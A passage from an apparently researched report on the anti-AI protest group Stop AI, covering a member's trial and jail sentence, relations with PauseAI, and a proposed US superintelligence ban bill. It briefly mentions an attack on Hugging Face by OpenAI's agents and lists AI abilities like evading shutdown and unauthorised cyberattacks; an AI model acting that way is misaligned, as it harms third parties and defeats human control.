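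His expertise was less useful on the other elements. He could explain why a reasonable person might fear AGI, but knowing how AI works doesn't help anyone judge whether a sit-in was the only way to stop it. His comparison with aeroplanes and medicines also suggests a lawful alternative, persuading governments to regulate AI the same way. Kaufmyn could answer that governments had not yet done so and that she didn't think there was time to wait.

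(Russell had recently testified in another case involving OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. ABC News reported that the judge there warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers. In Kaufmyn's case, those dangers were central to the defence.)

### Did the jury consider necessity?

The jury probably considered the necessity defence, but the evidence for this is indirect. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue it, and when the trial began it was still unclear whether the judge would allow it. Kaufmyn expected about ten days in court if he did, and fewer if he did not.

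David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, later said that "the jury rejected" her necessity defence, NDTV reports. IBTimes UK gives the same account. If they are right, Judge Michael Begert must have let the jurors consider the defence. Russell's appearance also suggests that he did, because an ordinary trespass trial does not need an expert on AI.

Still, Krueger may have been speaking imprecisely. He supported Kaufmyn at her press conference, and his nonprofit, Evitable, is loosely affiliated with Stop AI. The Hsiung ruling also gave Begert good grounds to refuse the instruction, since the sit-in was planned. Under the same ruling, the defence could have used Russell's testimony to show that Kaufmyn honestly believed she was acting lawfully, which would be another explanation for his appearance. Begert's ruling on necessity would settle the question if it becomes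 public.

The verdict shows very little about what the jurors thought of the risk of extinction. A necessity defence fails if any element is missing, so a juror could have believed everything Russell said and still voted to convict because the police had offered to let Kaufmyn move to the pavement.

### Guilty on four counts

The San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. The jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of all four misdemeanours.

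| Charge | Penal Code section | Conduct covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing a business and refusing to leave | Guilty, then apparently dismissed by the judge |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering property in order to obstruct a lawful business | Guilty |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with others to do something unlawful | Guilty |
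| Refusal to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or unlawful assembly after a warning | Guilty |

The last charge covers peaceful unlawful assemblies as well as riots, but the District Attorney's office describes it as refusing to disperse "at a riot", which makes the protest sound violent.

Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Begert dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues". She presumably meant section 602.1(a), since the other charge that mentions a business is for trespass. Section 602.1 exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the dismissal. Three convictions remained. In August, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* still listed interfering with a business among the charges for which Kaufmyn was in jail.

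Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. The court sentenced her to 14. Mishaan explained that each day in custody earned two days of credit, so Kaufmyn would serve seven, starting on Friday 14 August. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, or 16 eight-hour days.

The court also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The order probably made it illegal for her to hold a sign on the pavement where the police had offered to let her protest. Mishaan said they would challenge the order at the next court date.

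News outlets described Kaufmyn as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI. She may be the first to serve a sentence for such a protest, but Reichstadter had been in San Francisco County Jail awaiting trial eight months earlier.

### Public safety or the survival of humanity

Jenkins said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Early coverage, such as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), largely repeated her office's account. But in her announcement, Jenkins didn't identify anyone the sit-in endangered. A better argument for the prosecution is that the police let the protest continue and asked only that the protesters move. People can agree with Kaufmyn about extinction and still think OpenAI was entitled to have its doorway cleared.

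Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans" because she thought people weren't taking the danger seriously enough. She didn't change her mind about the sit-in, and promised to keep organising from her cell. She had served short jail terms before, for protests over nuclear weapons and international conflicts.

From the jail, she told Democracy Now! that the race to build AI might eventually kill everyone. She also said the technology was causing suicides and mass shootings, taking people's jobs and supporting mass surveillance. "This needs to stop," she said, but she did not mention a permanent ban in the broadcast remarks. Basing the necessity defence on present harms, as Ellen planned, would have made it easier to show an emergency. But locking one office for an afternoon would have done no more to prevent these harms than to prevent extinction.

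Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Both women accepted arrest for a cause, but Parks broke a segregation law that she wanted to abolish, and a later court case ended segregation on Montgomery's buses. Kaufmyn does not object to trespass laws as such, and occupying a company's doorway would still be illegal if governments banned AGI.

The judge who wrote the 1985 missile-plant opinion discussed civil disobedience in American history. He accepted that people might later see some illegal protests as necessary, but thought protesters must be prepared to "bear the short-term consequences of their actions". Kaufmyn likewise told Gazetteer SF before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences".

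### The unfinished cases

It is unclear whether Kaufmyn has appealed. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days to appeal a misdemeanour conviction. If Begert refused to let the jury consider necessity, Kaufmyn could challenge that decision, but the Hsiung ruling would make the challenge hard to win. She might do better if he also barred her from arguing that she honestly believed her actions were lawful, though that argument would help mainly with the 602(k) conviction.

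Reichstadter was out of jail by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened. He still faced charges from the blockades and the alleged breach of the stay-away order, and it is unclear how far either case has progressed. He would find it even harder than Kaufmyn to prove an emergency, because he locked the chain himself and announced his December protest a day in advance. Kirchner's case can't go to trial while he is missing.

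## Relations with other campaigns as calls for a ban spread (2025–2026)

In early 2025, Stop AI was on bad terms with much of the AI safety movement, the researchers and campaigners who also fear that AI could cause human extinction. That February, a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety research. The speaker was Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Transformer reports that the protester called Shah a "fucking murderer" and insulted the audience.

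In April, a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Transformer cites this as another example of Stop AI's hostility but does not say the protester was a member. Stop AI also criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky on social media, though he has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years and wants governments to ban it.

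Shah had a formal role at a company that builds advanced AI, but it is less clear why the group targeted Bengio and Yudkowsky. The demand for a permanent ban may be part of the reason. If nobody can control AGI, safety research is bound to fail, and it may also help the companies by making their work look responsible. Bengio and Yudkowsky want to stop superintelligence for now, but both could accept it if researchers learned how to make it safe. Supporters of a permanent ban may therefore see them as people who want to build the same thing later. This is a guess, because Transformer doesn't give the group's own reasons.

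Campaigners with milder methods were angry at the same establishment, though. ControlAI, a group that briefs politicians and holds no demonstrations, spends more than 500 words of its published plan criticising Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. Elmore has also become more critical of effective altruism. (Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder too, as Transformer discloses. Its description of Stop AI as "extremely adversarial" comes from a publication with ties to the people under attack.)

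Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, came from outside the safety movement. Torres appeared on the first episode of the group's podcast and posted a photograph in a "Stop AI" T-shirt. Torres had called effective altruism "sort of a cult" and warned in 2025 that members of the AI safety community might start talking about using force to prevent AGI, a risk Torres blamed mostly on Yudkowsky's writing. That November, Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, allegedly threatened OpenAI. Torres and Stop AI both denounced Kirchner's alleged actions.

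### PauseAI keeps its distance

After OpenAI locked down its offices, PauseAI US stated that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". In the same guide, Transformer reports that PauseAI co-organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024. Both can be true because the protest predated Stop AI, but someone who read only the statement could miss how recently PauseAI had worked with Kirchner.

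The international PauseAI network has separate leaders, who in 2026 explained their view of radical groups. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes borrow four roles from the movement strategist Bill Moyer. Citizens make a concern seem normal, change agents organise those citizens, reformers work inside institutions, and rebels use defiance to force the issue onto the public agenda. According to this theory, a movement tends to stall if one role is missing.

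They describe PauseAI as a change agent and write that radical activists help by widening the range of policies people will consider. Yet they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence or use tactics that would undermine PauseAI's aims. They list violent or illegal factions attaching themselves to PauseAI as one way it could fail. They think PauseAI could recover if it reacted quickly, but that a slow response would be catastrophic.

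PauseAI's leaders can therefore believe that a movement needs rebels and still refuse to appear beside them. Their stated test for an ally concerns violence and tactics, not how long a ban should last. Da Rui and Fournes were also asking for donations, with money left only until October 2026, so they had good reason to reassure cautious donors.

### After the attack on Altman's home

After the attempted firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026, news coverage linked the two groups, which neither wanted. Both condemned the attack and said that the suspect, a 20-year-old man, had never been a member. However, Goldman reports that he had used both groups' public forums.

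PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its Discord server over two years and said that none explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." That could mean committing a crime or writing to Congress, and a moderator would have had little reason to act on it at the time.

Stop AI described a shorter and stranger exchange with the man, who joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He got a firm yes and stopped posting, several months before the attack. The group's rule worked as intended on the forum, though it couldn't control what he did elsewhere. These accounts come from the groups themselves, which wanted to show that they had little to do with him.

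Fortune's headline called the pair "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the suspect. She felt "really smeared" by the connection and pointed out that the server belonged to the global network and was separate from her organisation's channels.

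Weiss-Blatt extended her criticism of "imminent doom" rhetoric to both groups. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI," though she accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. Whether a group wants a permanent ban or a pause hardly matters to this criticism, because the sign would suit either campaign.

Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made the group's nonviolent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do".

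### New ties and City Hall

By then, Stop AI had begun to cooperate more. In March 2026, it took part in a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race", a slogan that suits supporters of either a pause or a permanent ban. Its loose tie to Krueger's nonprofit Evitable, which aims to organise the public against large-scale risks from AI, also gave it an ally in the field it had been attacking. Russell's testimony for Kaufmyn also suggested that safety researchers would help members of the group despite disagreeing with its full demand.

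Both founders had left by the end of 2025, which probably made this easier. A group facing trial also has practical reasons to be polite to professors.

After her conviction, Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the group's members would take their cause to San Francisco's supervisors. She had particular hopes for the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from City College, where she taught and he sat on the board. He had also once attended her divorce party. The group had begun turning to City Hall before the court ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, so the order can't be the only reason for the change, but arrests and a pending trial may have contributed.

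A city can't ban AGI worldwide, but the supervisors could pass a resolution urging Congress to act. This would require little of them and give the campaign its first official support. Opponents of AI have won more concrete local victories over data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 elections and says about 33 restrictive ones passed. But those voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure, and it is much easier for a town to reject a data centre than to stop AI development.

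### What other campaigns would ban

Calls to ban superintelligence became much more common between October 2025 and the end of 2026. The campaigns used similar words but differed on how their bans would end.

The clearest call for a conditional ban is the statement that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are necessary, so a proof of safety would not be enough if the public still objected. But the signatories don't promise to lift the ban once both are met, or specify who would judge the consensus or how large a majority would count as strong buy-in.

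That wording meant that someone who wants a permanent ban could also sign. The actor Stephen Fry said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, the first condition can never be met. Bengio, who also signed, spoke of what scientists must learn to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Russell thought the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense".

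The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This is better evidence for Stop AI's cause than the older polls in its proposal, because it covers superintelligence and a halt together. However, it measures support for a conditional delay, not for the permanent ban Stop AI demands.

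Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's campaign asks for an international treaty to ban the development of superintelligence and gives no condition for ending the ban. But in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the campaign's stated reason is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. That reason would no longer apply if someone found quite different techniques and understood them well. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute is explicitly conditional.

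Unlike Stop AI, which holds small protests, the book's campaign will schedule a march in Washington only after 100,000 people have pledged to come, because it thinks small marches can "send the wrong message". By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target. That is about fifty times the crowd Stop AI usually draws, although pledging takes far less effort than protesting.

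### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders, an independent from Vermont, sponsored it with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to support an outright ban.

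The bill combines a temporary pause on AI development with a ban on superintelligence. The pause would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. Afterwards, developers would need the department's approval. The ban on superintelligence would not expire, and Landes points out that only another act of Congress could reverse it.

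Stop AI's first compute cap uses the same number, but it would have governments destroy every network above it. The Sanders bill would freeze those systems and later let approved ones return. It also lets the head of the department adjust the threshold every year, which might cover models like DeepSeek-V3, which fell below a fixed cap.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary published with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. That would have covered AGI, and perhaps some chatbots already on sale. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's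 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

Even the narrower description leaves unclear which humans the AI has to outperform. Brockman said OpenAI's Astra model, released on the day of the announcement, might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Astra could arguably qualify as superintelligence under the bill if compared with an average adult, but probably not if compared with the best expert in every field.

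The campaigns would therefore treat the mathematicians of 2040 differently. Stop AI would ban their design whether it matched people or surpassed them. The mathematicians would meet both conditions of the October 2025 statement if experts agreed with the proof and the public approved. Under the Sanders bill, the new department could approve a design that only matched people, but one that surpassed them in most domains would stay illegal however good the proof was.

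The bill would also restrict systems with "precursor" abilities. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, lists evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks, help with designing weapons of mass destruction, and AI that improves itself. The department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence itself, but it would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from precursor systems, which suggests that a developer could make some of those systems legal again.

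People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose the right to operate. A member of Stop AI might well call these penalties a proportionate response to attempted murder, but a court would impose them, under a law that applied only to future acts.

Even supporters of this permanent ban often give conditional reasons for it. Sanders objected to systems that humanity "cannot fully control", and Casar to those "too powerful to control". Neither argument applies to a superintelligence that people could control, though both men may doubt that one is possible. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". These supporters resemble Ellen, who says "never" because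 of a prediction about control.

The bill went to committee in both chambers and was still there in early November, when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described its terms. Republicans controlled Congress, and President Trump had told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* judged that Trump didn't know the technical meaning of the word, since he wanted it to replace "artificial intelligence" in government documents. But he clearly opposed slowing development.

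The Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. The next day, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman who had helped introduce the House bill, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and repeated both demands. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), he argued that voters across the country had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI.

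The bill still has poor prospects. It lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it, and two thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. Many Democrats may prefer the pause without the ban, or rules that include neither.

There is no sign that Stop AI influenced the bill. In their announcement, the sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and AI companies' safety promises, but no protest. Because of the bill, however, Stop AI's members can now ask a senator to vote for a permanent ban, which they couldn't do when the blockades began.

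### Does "never" go with lawbreaking?

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry after two hours, four times as many as at Stop AI's blockade of February 2025. The protest is a useful test of whether wanting a permanent ban leads people to break the law, because if it did, the campaigns that demand one should also be the ones with arrests.

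The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT had organised the occupation. They wanted politicians to "Dump Big Tech" by breaking with the industry's money and influence, and one of the students spoke about jobs, drinking water and elections. Neither the organisers' demand nor the student's concerns require any ban on AGI.

| Campaign | Demand | What would end the halt | Method | Lawful? |
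|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on AGI, later on superintelligence | Nothing | Blockades, rallies, now City Hall | Often not in 2024–2025 |
| No AGI (Kirchner, early 2024) | Never build AGI | Nothing | Rally with PauseAI US | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence, with a pause on advanced AI | Nothing for the ban; a working regulator for the pause | Legislation | Yes |
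| PauseAI | Conditional pause | Proof of safety and democratic control | Protests, lobbying | Yes |
| PauseAI US | Conditional pause | Evidence that AI is safe | Protests, lobbying | Yes |
| October 2025 statement | Conditional ban on superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Signatures, publicity | Yes |
| Trazzi and Sheremet | Conditional promise to halt | Depends on other companies and a later agreement | Hunger strike | Yes |
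| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Treaty banning superintelligence | Not stated | Book, pledged march | Yes |
| Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT | "Dump Big Tech" | No halt demanded | Occupation | No, 13 arrests |

The Sanders bill and the No AGI rally show that people can demand a permanent ban lawfully, and the Washington occupation shows that people break the law over AI without demanding one. The table gives only weak evidence of a link between permanent demands and lawbreaking. No campaign in it combines a conditional ban with lawbreaking, but only one of the seven campaigns with a clearly permanent or conditional demand broke the law. Three of those seven demand a permanent ban, so if the type of demand made no difference, there would still be a three-in-seven chance that the lawbreaking campaign was one of them.

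PauseAI's rules also partly explain why that combination does not appear in the table. Members who want to break the law, for example by chaining a door, have to leave, as Kirchner and Reichstadter did, and the table then counts their lawbreaking under another campaign. The seven campaigns are not fully independent, since Kirchner had been involved in at least three of them: PauseAI, No AGI and Stop AI.

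Experience in other movements seems to explain the choice of method better, since people may bring along the methods they already know. Sunrise had held sit-ins in politicians' offices since 2018, and Reichstadter had occupied a bridge over abortion rights before he protested against AI. PauseAI's leaders in the United States and Britain came partly from effective altruism, where people are more used to writing policy papers than blocking doors.

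### Would blockades make a pause look moderate?

A radical group can affect other groups in its movement even if it fails to win its own demand. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make moderate groups more acceptable, and negative if the public blames the whole movement for the radicals' actions.

The best experimental evidence comes from Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, who ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in 2022, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, while the researchers varied the tactics and agenda of another group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, but a radical agenda did not have this effect. Radical tactics made the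 moderates seem less radical by contrast, so participants identified with them more.

Stop AI is radical in both its tactics and its demands, and the experiments suggest that only the radical tactics would help PauseAI. Blocking doors might make a lawful pause campaign look moderate, but demanding a permanent ban in a lawful speech probably wouldn't. The comparison is loose, because chaining the doors of an empty office is much milder than the tactics in the experiments.

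Just Stop Oil's roadblocks are a closer match. In November 2022, the group disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. In a study published in 2024, Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues compared surveys of 1,415 people in Britain from before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth more strongly than before.

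The study has no comparison group that missed the protests, and the annual UN climate summit, held at the same time, could also have made people warmer towards an environmental charity. The link with individual awareness makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because someone who follows climate news closely would have heard more about both the protests and the summit.

For a group as small as Stop AI, the main difficulty is that most people have never heard of it. Suppose the M25 protests caused the whole rise of 2.6 points, and that everyone in Britain knew about them. If only 2% of Americans knew about Stop AI, and each reacted just as strongly, support for PauseAI would rise by:

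2.6 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

Pollsters would need two separate samples of roughly 15 million people each to detect such a small change reliably. The 2% is an assumption, but even at 20% the effect would be only half a percentage point. It is unclear whether anyone has run a similar study of AI protests.

National polls might miss an effect on a smaller audience. OpenAI's employees, San Francisco politicians and reporters who cover AI are far more likely to have heard of Stop AI, and some of them have more influence on AI policy than a typical voter. A legislator who has seen a chained door on the news may find a meeting with PauseAI reassuring. But neither study tested legislators or company employees.

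Extreme protest actions can also reduce support for the movements behind them, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in six experiments published in 2020. Together, these studies suggest that Stop AI would lose support because of its blockades, while more moderate campaigns would get any benefit. Until 2026, those campaigns mostly called for a conditional halt, so a successful blockade might have moved the public closer to an outcome that Stop AI rejects. The Sanders bill reduces this problem because a lawful campaign for a permanent ban could now also benefit from the contrast with Stop AI.

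All of this depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments read about two clearly different organisations, but newspaper readers see PauseAI and Stop AI in one headline about a firebombing. If readers take them for the same group, the contrast disappears and PauseAI shares the blame. Elmore expects the public to get better at distinguishing them as the subject becomes more familiar. Until then, PauseAI has to keep saying publicly that it doesn't work with Stop AI. It would also need to do this to benefit from Stop AI's blockades.
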